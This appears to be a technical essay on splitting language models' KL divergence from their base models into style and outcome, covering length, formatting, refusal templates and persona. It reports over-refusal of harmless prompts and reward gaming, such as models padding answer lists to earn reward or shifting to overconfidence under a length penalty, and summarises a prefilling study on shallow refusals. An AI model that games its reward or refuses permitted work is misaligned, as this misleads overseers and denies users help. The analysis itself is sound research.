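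Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, show a different pattern. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured how often 1.5-billion-parameter models would have chosen a different next token. For small models without reasoning training, the rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Much of the disagreement came at the start of sentences. Within a sentence, the rate dropped from around 40% to around 15% over the first several tokens.

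The difference in size complicates the comparison, since neither small model is the large one's reference model. But size alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. When Li and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason on similar data, disagreement was low from the beginning.

The models often disagreed on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues call these stylistic, but "wait" can introduce a check that catches a mistake. If the stated score is correctness, a "wait" that leads to a corrected answer isn't style, though one that the model writes out of habit before repeating itself may well be.

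Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, provide some evidence that such words can matter. They found that a model gave words such as "wait", "another" and "consider" higher probability when it couldn't see a correct solution than when it could. They then changed GRPO to give extra weight, within correct answers, to tokens that were more likely without the solution. Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way averaged 22.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.0% with ordinary GRPO. The method strengthened every token of this kind, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of "wait", but it is a reason not to assume that these words are only stylistic.

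### A share of positions is not a share of nats

Suppose 12 of the 200 tokens in a response (6%) are at shifted positions. The table shows how much of the divergence those 12 positions could account for.

| Nats at each shifted position | Nats at each other position | Total nats | Share held by the 12 shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 73.6 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 24% |

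In the first row, 6% of positions account for about 90% of the divergence. Post-training can therefore change a model substantially even when few tokens shift. But 6% of positions could also account for only a quarter of the divergence, so the percentage of shifted positions doesn't show how concentrated the divergence is.

Counting stylistic words among the shifted tokens has the same problem. Suppose nine of the 12 shifted tokens are stylistic and contribute 2 nats of divergence each, while the other three contribute 6 nats each. Three-quarters of the shifted tokens are stylistic, but they account for only half of the divergence at the shifted positions.

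A token's rank under the base model is also a poor measure of divergence in nats. If a token ranks fourth or lower, the base model gives it a probability of at most 25%, so a policy that always chooses it diverges by at least ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, at that position. But when the base model spreads its predictions widely, the top-ranked token may have a probability of only 10%. A policy that always chooses that token diverges by 2.3 nats, yet Lin and colleagues' method would classify the position as unshifted.

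The ranking method would miss many of the changes that reinforcement learning makes. *Sparse but Critical* looked at positions where the JS divergence was above 0.1. At these positions, more than 80% of DAPO's top choices and more than 90% of SimpleRL's were already in the base model's top three, so the ranking method would not count them as shifted. But the paper also swapped tokens between the models and found that a small number of high-divergence positions largely determines how many problems a model solves.

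The number of changed positions can fall while the largest changes grow. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with two different limits on how far an update could raise a token's probability. The stricter limit changed fewer positions but produced larger divergence at the most heavily changed ones.

Small differences can also add up over a long response. If 98% of the positions in a 2,000-token answer (1,960 positions) each diverge by only 0.005 nats, they contribute 9.8 nats in total, more than the 9.2 nats from the stock opening phrase.

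Top-p truncation can hide some of these small differences. If the base model gives a token a probability of 96% and the policy gives it 99.9%, a 95% cutoff leaves only that token in both distributions, so the measured divergence is zero. The full KL divergence is about 0.04 nats, depending slightly on how the remaining probability is spread. The overall pattern the Qwen team found doesn't depend on truncation, but positions with near-zero divergence may still make up a noticeable part of the total.

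A training log can also make a divergence look small by averaging it over tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the smoothed KL divergence in one GRPO run stayed below 0.004 while the average response grew to about 1,330 tokens. If the KL figure is a per-token average, as is common in training logs, the total could be as high as 5.3 nats per response. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 550 samples gives the same divergence.

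### Divergence on true and false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, come closer to splitting a divergence by content. They trained Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Another model with web search marked each factual claim in a response as supported or unsupported, and the researchers calculated the average KL divergence per token for each kind.

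In the trained model's own responses, the average divergence was 0.0187 nats per token for unsupported claims and 0.0151 for supported ones, a difference of 24%. In the original model's responses, with the divergence measured in the opposite direction, the figures were 0.0166 and 0.0127, a difference of 31%. Both differences are larger than the 10–20% given in the paper's main text, but they are small compared with the standard deviations between responses, which ranged from 0.007 to 0.012.

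The paper's per-token averages and claim counts allow a rough estimate of how the total divergence on claims was split. The trained model made about 63 claims per response, about 16 of them unsupported. If supported and unsupported claims were equally long, the unsupported ones would make up 25% of the claims and account for about 29% of the divergence on claims, measured in nats. Most of that divergence was therefore probably on supported claims, even though the training targeted false ones.

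This split leaves out all the text between claims, including greetings, headings and transitions, which probably contains much of the style. Prasad and colleagues don't report the divergence on that text. Lin and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the Qwen team don't report what share of the divergence falls on stylistic tokens either. For now, the claim that most of the shift is stylistic is based on which words often appear at shifted positions, rather than on a measured share of the divergence.

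### How to estimate a share in nats

A study could estimate this share by choosing positions in proportion to their divergence and asking people to label them:

1. State the score, and draw responses from the policy at temperature 1.
2. At each position, calculate the exact KL divergence between the policy's next-token distribution and the reference model's.
3. Pool the positions from all the responses and sample from them, with the chance of choosing each position proportional to its KL divergence.
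4. For each chosen position, show people the prompt, the text so far and the likely next tokens under each model. Don't show them the size of the divergence. Ask whether the difference between the two sets of tokens would affect the score, and let them answer "style", "outcome" or "unclear".
5. Calculate the percentage of chosen positions with each label.

Positions are chosen with probability proportional to their divergence, so one with 3 nats is 150 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.02. The percentage of chosen positions labelled "style" therefore directly estimates the share of nats on stylistic choices. With 400 independently chosen positions, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. It will be somewhat larger if many positions come from the same few responses.

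People can label a position "unclear" instead of guessing, which gives a range for style's share of the divergence. In the 39.8-nat example, suppose they label eight of the 12 shifted positions "style", the other four "outcome", and the remaining 188 positions "unclear". Style then accounts for 60% to 70% of the divergence.

People may misjudge which choices affect the score, so it helps to check some of their labels by experiment. Kim and colleagues offer a useful measure of a position's influence: the average gap between the chance of a correct answer after each possible next token and the overall chance at that point, with likelier tokens given more weight. If two tokens are equally likely, and the model goes on to answer correctly 70% of the time after one and 30% after the other, the influence is 20 percentage points. If the chances are the same after both, the influence is zero and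 the position is inert.

To check a token's label, one can take one token from the policy and another from the reference model, have the policy continue many times from each, and compare the average scores. This takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate near 50%, 100 continuations from each token give a standard error of 7 percentage points in the difference, and reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 800 from each. The policy may also recover from an unhelpful token, making a choice that would have mattered to a weaker model appear to have no effect.

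Divergence from the reference model can't replace this check, because it can be zero at a token that determines whether the answer is right. For example, the model and its reference might both split their probability evenly between "add" and "multiply" at a point where only one leads to the right answer.

### The first token of a style takes most of the cost

The main bias in this procedure comes from comparing the models on text that the policy has already started. As with the stock opening phrase, starting a style adds more to the measured divergence than continuing it. If the policy has raised its use of bulleted lists from 5% to 95% of responses, the first bullet adds about 2.9 nats and later bullets may add almost nothing. Nearly all the divergence due to the list format then falls on one token, even though the whole response is a list.

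The same effect may explain part of the fall in divergence that Lin and colleagues observed. A low divergence late in a response means that the base model would continue in the same style, even if that style is distinctive. Likewise, if a solution commits to a good method in its opening sentence, the base model may predict the remaining steps easily, and most of the divergence due to the choice of method will fall on that sentence.

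This matters because many early tokens reflect both style and outcome. Suppose the score is correctness and the prompt is a yes-or-no question. The base model begins with "Yes" 1% of the time, "No" 1% of the time, and some discussion the rest of the time. The policy always answers first, with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10%. Suppose also that answering first doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The divergence at the first token is 4.3 nats.

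Of those 4.3 nats, ln(1/0.02), or 3.9, come from putting the answer first, which is a style feature here. The other 0.4 come from favouring "Yes" over "No". Labelling the whole position "outcome" because "Yes" is the answer attributes about ten times too many nats to the outcome. Labelling it "style" overlooks the 0.4 nats that are the only part that could affect correctness.

A token that affects what the model does can also be mistaken for style. An early "sorry" may look like a courtesy, but if it commits the model to refusing, most of the refusal's divergence from the reference model falls on that word.

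It is therefore better to first separate out the divergence due to obvious features of whole responses, such as whether they contain a list or begin with the answer, using the formula for feature frequencies. In the yes-or-no example, this reduces the first-token KL from 4.3 nats to the 0.4 nats that concern the answer. People can then label positions in the remaining divergence by comparing the policy with the reference model's responses that have the same features. For features that appear late in a response, this requires sampling many continuations to estimate how likely the reference model is to produce the feature from each position onwards.

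## Formatting and length

Length is the hardest of these features to separate out because it adds to the divergence in two ways. The divergence is summed over more tokens in a longer response, and the policy also diverges each time it keeps writing where the base model might have stopped.

### More tokens, and later stops

If a policy's wording diverges from the base model's by 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token response has a total divergence of 2 nats and a 400-token response has 8, even though the wording of the longer response is no more unusual at any point.

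Suppose the base model ends its response after any given sentence with probability 20%, which gives an average of five sentences. The policy differs only in that it stops with probability 5%, which gives an average of 20. At each sentence end, the two models diverge by 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.094 nats, which adds up to 1.9 nats over 20 sentences.

A policy that always writes exactly 20 sentences has the same average length but diverges by 5.8 nats, because it must continue after each of the first 19 sentences and then stop after the twentieth. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 940 responses gives the same divergence. The divergence therefore depends on the whole distribution of lengths, not just the average. Anyone can measure the length of a finished response, so the formula for feature frequencies applies, with a bin for each range of lengths.

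Total and per-token divergence can rank two policies in opposite orders, even when each policy's divergence is spread evenly over its responses and each policy's own responses are all about the same length.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 100 | 500 |
| Wording (nats per token) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Stopping (nats per response) | 0 | 2 |
| Total (nats) | 8 | 12 |
| Total divided by length | 0.080 | 0.024 |
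| Sum over the first 100 tokens | 8 | 2.4 |

B has the larger total, but A diverges more than three times as much per token. By the chain rule, the last row is itself a KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the first 100 tokens. It shows that B's total is larger because B writes more.

### How much of the reward comes from length

Preference training often makes responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and reward models for three kinds of task. They then grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each range.

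| Task | Average tokens before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| Dialogue with synthetic preferences (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT responses from before and after training fell in the same length range. A stronger penalty on divergence kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15.1%. The technical answers were already near the length limit before PPO, which may explain why length mattered less for them.

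The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for being close to a target length. An automated judge compared the trained policies' responses with those of the model before PPO. The policy trained only on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogue. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%.

Picking long responses was less effective than training for length. Drawing eight responses from the original model and keeping the longest won 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. On WebGPT and dialogue, these responses were longer than those of the policy trained on length, so the judge wasn't choosing on length alone, and the training must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the divergence penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive ones.

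Removing the preference for length from the reward model is difficult. Balancing the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But it also lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned about people's preferences seems to have been that they favor longer answers.

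### Lists, bold text and emojis

People also tend to choose longer answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, against 160 for the rejected ones. Longer answers may also be better, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

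For a cleaner test of formatting, the team took responses with a given feature, removed only that feature, and asked judges and reward models to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge or reward model | Bold preferred | List preferred | Emoji preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
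| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

The biases are strong but vary between reward models, so a policy's formatting may depend on which reward model was used to train it. Very little data can create such a bias. Adding list-favouring pairs equal to 0.7% of a preference dataset raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

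Training can turn a slight preference into a near-universal habit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, a response with a reward higher by δ wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). If bold text adds 0.3 to the reward, people prefer the bold version only 57% of the time. But the exact solution to the standard training objective multiplies the odds of bold text by exp(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 20, so a model that used bold text half the time before training uses it 95% of the time afterward. This adds 0.5 nats to the divergence. In experiments by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, training increased the use of bold text and lists even when the reward model favored bold only weakly and lists hardly at all.

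Leaderboards now try to correct for style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that ranks models. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that controls for length and formatting.

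These corrections are observational. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length.

Judges' preferences can also differ from other measures of quality. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that people and models rated some answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that model judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well post-training worked. A policy's win rate is therefore weak evidence that its divergence reflects anything except style.

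### Length matters most at small divergences

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that length dominated divergence after light training rather than heavy training. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They varied β to allow different amounts of divergence.

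For each DPO-trained model, they then computed the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for each response, and tested how well length alone predicted it. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models kept closer to the reference model. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to diverge, relies more on simple features.

Some of this relationship is automatic, because each token in the policy's own responses adds a positive amount to the log-ratio on average. Longer responses therefore tend to have larger log-ratios even if the policy has no preference for length. The share of variation that length explains is also different from its share of the divergence. If every response had a log-ratio between 19 and 21, length could explain all of the variation without accounting for most of the 20 nats. Even so, the result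 is a reason not to assume that a policy with a small divergence has changed little in style.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that penalizes length. At a given length, its summaries won more often, but at small divergences it did worse overall than ordinary DPO. The penalty also didn't prevent overoptimization, in which performance rises with divergence and then falls, so length was evidently not the only flaw that training could exploit.

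### What happens when training penalizes length

Suppose a developer penalizes length and the policy's responses shrink back to the base model's usual length. The part of the divergence due to length falls to nearly zero, but the rest doesn't necessarily reflect better answers.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a counterexample. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty had shifted the training pressure from length to expressing confidence.

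Results from Zhang, Xiong and colleagues show a similar shift. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, and the new version preferred lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

Corrections can also go too far. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested a correction based only on length, using pairs of answers where one is better. The correction raised a reward model's accuracy from 42% to 72% on hard pairs, where style and quality conflict, but lowered it from 87.6% to 46.3% on easy pairs. The corrected model seems to have replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones, though this was a single run.

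Tests that hold correctness fixed can catch this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths answers that a model has lengthened without making them wrong. The goal is a reward model that doesn't prefer a wrong answer because of its length. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real comparisons in which people preferred an answer over another that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

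Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded. They recommend tracking several features at once in the responses that the trained policy writes. Measuring a divergence already requires those responses, so checking them for confidence as well as length takes little extra work.

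### Training selected the style

One can fairly object to calling any of this mere style. If responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, then training selected for length, and the divergence reflects that selection.

This is correct relative to the reward model's score. Keeping the longest of eight responses is best-of-n sampling with length as the score. Its divergence is at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, and all of it comes from selection. But the divergence doesn't show that the policy pursues some further result, such as helping the reader.

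In the experiment with a length-only reward, the reward depended only on the number of tokens, so it could not favour a helpful answer over an unhelpful one of the same length. The judge still preferred the trained policy on all three tasks. Training had selected for length, but someone who saw only the win rates and the divergence could easily conclude that it had selected for helpfulness.

This policy writes 200 words whether the reader needs an explanation or a date. It is certainly optimized in the sense that training shaped it, but if it also adjusted its answers to get results, it would presumably write a paragraph for the explanation and a single line for the date.

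For some scores, length and formatting are part of the result. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that style affects how people take in information and shouldn't be dismissed as superficial. His example is Starling Beta, a chat model whose preference training made its answers longer and moved it up ten places in Chatbot Arena. If the score is what Arena users prefer, at least some of the added length reflects goal pursuit rather than style.

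### The matched-style test

To avoid having to list style features one by one, researchers can instead show the base model the policy's style and measure the divergence again:

1. Write a few example questions and answers in the policy's style, with similar length and formatting, on topics that don't appear in the test prompts.
2. Write a second set with the same questions and the same information, in plain prose.
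3. Draw responses from the policy using its normal prompt.
4. Measure the divergence of these responses from the base model three times: with the question alone, with the plain examples before it, and with the styled examples before it.
5. Draw responses from the base model under each of the three prompts, and grade them by the stated score.

The plain examples are needed because any examples make a base model behave more like an assistant. Lin and colleagues note that a base model given only a question may repeat it or add questions of its own. Suppose the three divergences are 30, 22 and 12 nats. The fall from 30 to 22 comes from showing the base model that it should answer, and the fall from 22 to 12 comes from the style of the examples.

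Step 5 checks whether the style affects the outcome. If the styled examples include step-by-step working and this makes the base model more accurate, some of those 10 nats may have contributed to correctness, so we can't count them all as style.

The last 12 nats are not necessarily evidence of goal pursuit either, because three examples can't convey every habit and a small base model may not follow them reliably. The fall in divergence is the average log-ratio between the base model with examples and without them, measured on the policy's responses. Unlike a KL divergence, it can be negative if the examples make the base model worse at predicting those responses.

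### Prompting compared with tuning

Lin and colleagues tried this kind of prompting in 2023, although they compared scores instead of divergences. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before the question, made up of a system prompt and three fixed examples. The example answers open in an engaging way, list their points and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table gives the average scores.

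| Base model | Question in a simple template | Plain examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | not reported | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For Llama 2 7B, plain examples helped only a little, while URIAL nearly closed the gap with the tuned model. Not all of that gain is due to style, because URIAL also added the system prompt. Its answers were also longer, at 200 words against 87 with plain examples. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long, formatted answers, we can't tell from the grades how much better the answers were.

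Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the LIMA study had proposed earlier in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to tune it.

Even then, base models prompted with URIAL were weak at coding and maths compared with OpenAI's models, as were the other open models in the comparison. Lin and colleagues said that tuning might still be necessary for those tasks and for interactive agents.

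Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong for current models. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but says those gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. He points out that reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests. He also notes that new post-training raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged.

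These examples are good evidence that post-training does more than adjust tone, but weaker evidence against the claim about where abilities come from, because post-training might bring out abilities the base model already had. Lambert favours a version of that view for lighter post-training but doubts that it fits models post-trained with a great deal of compute.

Calling a divergence "superficial" can also mislead, because the few positions that RLVR changes most can largely determine how many problems a model solves. The matched-style test can measure how much of a divergence a prompt accounts for, but finding out whether the rest matters requires grading the answers.

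### When the checker grades the format

In RLVR, the format of an answer can determine whether it earns any reward. Suppose a checker reads only the last line of each response. The base model finds the correct answer in 40% of attempts, but it puts its final answer on the last line only half the time, whether or not that answer is correct, so it scores 20%. After training, the policy always puts its answer on the last line and still finds the correct one 40% of the time. Its score doubles to 40%, while the change in format adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence from the base model.

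Those 0.69 nats of divergence are outcome-directed selection under the checker's score, but they are style if the stated score is whether the response contains the right answer anywhere, since the policy hasn't improved on that score.

A badly designed format can also reward length directly. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models trained with rewards for giving a list of possible answers. Some learned to write very long lists, occasionally with more than 100 items. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, so the extra items could earn reward without better medical judgement. Adding a penalty for list length made the model balance finding the answer against keeping the list short.

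One can measure how much of a reported RLVR gain comes from format by regrading the base model with a checker that accepts the right answer wherever it appears, or by showing the base model the required format in its prompt. In the last-line example, either method would raise the base model's score from 20% to 40% and account for the whole gain. If the policy had scored 70%, the remaining 30 points would need another explanation.

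## Refusal templates and the assistant persona

When the policy gives a stock refusal, it declines a request that the base model might have answered, and it does so in fixed wording. Declining affects whether the user gets harmful content. The wording usually has no effect on that, but it can add more to the divergence than declining does, often at the same few tokens.

### Stock openings

The best-known measurements are of models that are now old. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A tuned version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

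The researchers then supplied the first words of the base models' answers and let the models continue. GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the Llama base model's reply with any of the five refusal openings tested reduced its rate of harmful responses to between 2.1% and 16.4%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so post-training could make it much safer just by making it start one.

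Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at each token, and found it much higher at the first few tokens than later. They conclude that most of the divergence from safety training occurs in those first tokens. But they measured it on harmful answers that another model wrote and that the chat model would almost never write. The later values therefore show that once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. They don't measure how far the two models differ in the middle of a refusal.

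### Why the first tokens change most

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that two base models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave to each successive token of these responses. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off.

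This helps explain where training has its effect. In supervised fine-tuning, each example raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to one minus its current probability. A refusal's first word might have a probability of 0.1%, which makes this factor 0.999, while a later word that already has a probability of 99% has a factor of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO at the start of training, assuming that the base model gives each later token a probability near 1.

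Real models don't become that certain. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, and at that level the push is still half its maximum. But later tokens may still change little if the training refusals continue in the same variety of ways as the base model's own would, because the pushes from different examples then point in different directions and cancel on average.

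If every refusal followed one script, the per-token differences in log-probability between the policy and the base model wouldn't cancel. When the base model gives the tokens of a fixed text an average probability of 0.5, a policy that always writes that text diverges by at least 0.69 nats per token on average, or about 28 nats over 40 tokens. A refusal with fixed wording only in its opening therefore adds far less divergence than one with fixed wording throughout.

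Qi and colleagues explain the small divergence after a harmful opening differently. They argue that training gives the model little practice at refusing after it has begun to comply. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, which rarely start harmfully once it has learned to refuse.

### The decision and the wording

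The formula for splitting off a style feature also separates the decision to refuse from its wording:

KL(π ‖ ref) = KL(decision) + π(refuse) · KL(refusals) + π(answer) · KL(answers)

Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request 30% of the time and uses a certain stock phrase in 1% of its refusals. Another policy always refuses with that phrase and otherwise continues as the base model would. The decision to refuse contributes ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, to this policy's divergence from the base model, and the wording contributes ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. The contributions of decision and wording would be different for other policies.

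| Policy | Decision (nats) | Wording (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses, with the stock phrase | 1.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Always refuses, in the base model's own range of wordings | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always refuses, with a phrase found in 10% of base refusals | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Refuses 30% of the time, with the stock phrase | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The second and fourth policies have similar totals, but one never answers the harmful request and the other answers it as often as the base model does.

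The rates that Qi and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of how much the decision to avoid harm adds to the divergence in real models. Llama 2's base version avoided harm in 31.4% of answers and its chat version in all of them, a divergence of about 1.2 nats. For Gemma, whose tuned version still gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, the figure is 1.8 nats. These are lower bounds because they pool the prompts. They also count every harmless answer as a refusal, though some may just have been useless. Even so, if the total divergence on such prompts were 20 nats, most of it would come from something other than the decision to avoid harm.

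The supplied openings also show when the decision to refuse is settled. After "I apologize", the Llama base model still gave a harmful answer 14.4% of the time, so a policy that starts this way and is never harmful must diverge from the base model by at least another 0.16 nats. After "I apologize, but I cannot", this minimum falls to 0.02 nats. Choosing the longer opening therefore settles much of the decision as well as the wording. The split accounts for this because it compares all refusals with all other answers, however they begin.

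Whether a refusal's wording is style depends on what the score measures. "I cannot" and "I'm not able to" are interchangeable if the score measures whether the user obtains dangerous instructions. But if it measures whether someone in distress seeks help, a refusal that suggests where to find help may do better than one that doesn't.

The decision to refuse also needs to be compared on harmless prompts, because a policy that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful ones. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data cut refusals of harmless test prompts from 47.7% to 22.3%, while the safety score on harmful prompts fell only from 99.0 to 96.1. A divergence measured on harmful prompts alone would barely distinguish how the two versions decide when to refuse.

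### Divergence that persists through the response

Sun and colleagues designed their method to change more than the opening of a response. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from 100 examples to assess a request, identify the risk, justify its judgment, refuse, and suggest something safer. GPT-4o then grades its reasoning for explicit safety analysis and harmless content, and its answer for usefulness and consistency with the reasoning. The trained model's KL divergence from its starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and stayed low on general prompts. The starting model was already a reasoning model, so this doesn't measure divergence from a pretrained base model.

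The sustained divergence may be a sign that training changed how the model reasons about safety, but it could also come from a longer refusal template. Each of the template's five steps can begin with words that the starting model would seldom use, which adds to the divergence well after the first sentence.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that both readings are partly right. Without the reward for safety analysis, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 99.6 to 93.7 on a benchmark of harmful requests, but from 78.0 to 52.1 on a benchmark that also grades the reasoning. Much of the written analysis may be style if the stated score covers only the final answer, but the analysis matters more if the score covers harmful details in the reasoning. Sun and colleagues didn't report how the divergence changed without that reward, so nobody can say how many nats each part accounts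 for.

When a model gives reasons for refusing, those words are not necessarily evidence that it refused for those reasons. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) altered a tuned model's internal activations to make it refuse, then looked for the tokens whose probability rose most. At the first token, these were openers such as "I" and "Sorry". Over the first seven tokens, they included "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which the paper interprets as a shift from how to refuse to why. But these tokens were found using harmless prompts, which the altered model also refused, so in that experiment "illegal" accompanied refusals even when nothing illegal was at stake.

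### A character adds at most −ln q

Stock refusals are one habit of the character that a chat model plays. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model learns to simulate many kinds of speaker, real and fictional, because it has to predict text by many authors. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

This view has a precise consequence for KL divergence. Suppose the base model is a mixture of characters, where character c has prior probability w_c and would answer a prompt with distribution p_c:

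ref(y|x) = Σ w_c · p_c(y|x)

Let the Assistant be one of these characters, with prior probability q, and suppose the policy is exactly that character, so π = p_Assistant. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the Assistant's own term:

ref(y|x) ≥ q · π(y|x)

Dividing gives π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ≤ 1/q for every response. The average of the logarithm therefore can't exceed −ln q:

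KL(π ‖ ref) ≤ −ln q

The bound does not depend on the length of the response. If the base model would produce the Assistant one time in a thousand, choosing it adds at most 6.9 nats to the divergence. If the base model would produce it one time in a million, choosing it adds at most 13.8 nats.

Bayes' rule shows why later text adds so little to the log-ratio. The ratio π/ref equals the base model's probability that the speaker is the Assistant, given the response, divided by its prior probability, q. Suppose q is 1% and the probability rises to 50% after one sentence. The log-ratio is then ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The rest of the response can add at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats, because the probability can't exceed 100%. As it approaches 100%, the base model's predictions approach the Assistant's.

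The ceiling holds for a whole conversation only if the user's messages don't keep lowering the Assistant's probability. Suppose that probability has reached 99%, and an emotional message from the user lowers it to 50% by making a different sort of speaker more likely. The policy's next reply can then add another 0.68 nats as it raises the probability back to 99%.

### Using the bound as a test

Plotting the running total of a divergence against response length tests whether a change of character could explain it. If it does, the curve must flatten below −ln q under the mixture assumption. A curve that keeps rising by 0.02 nats per token would eventually pass that limit, so under the same assumption a change of character alone could not explain the divergence.

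| Tokens | Total (nats) | Largest prior probability that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
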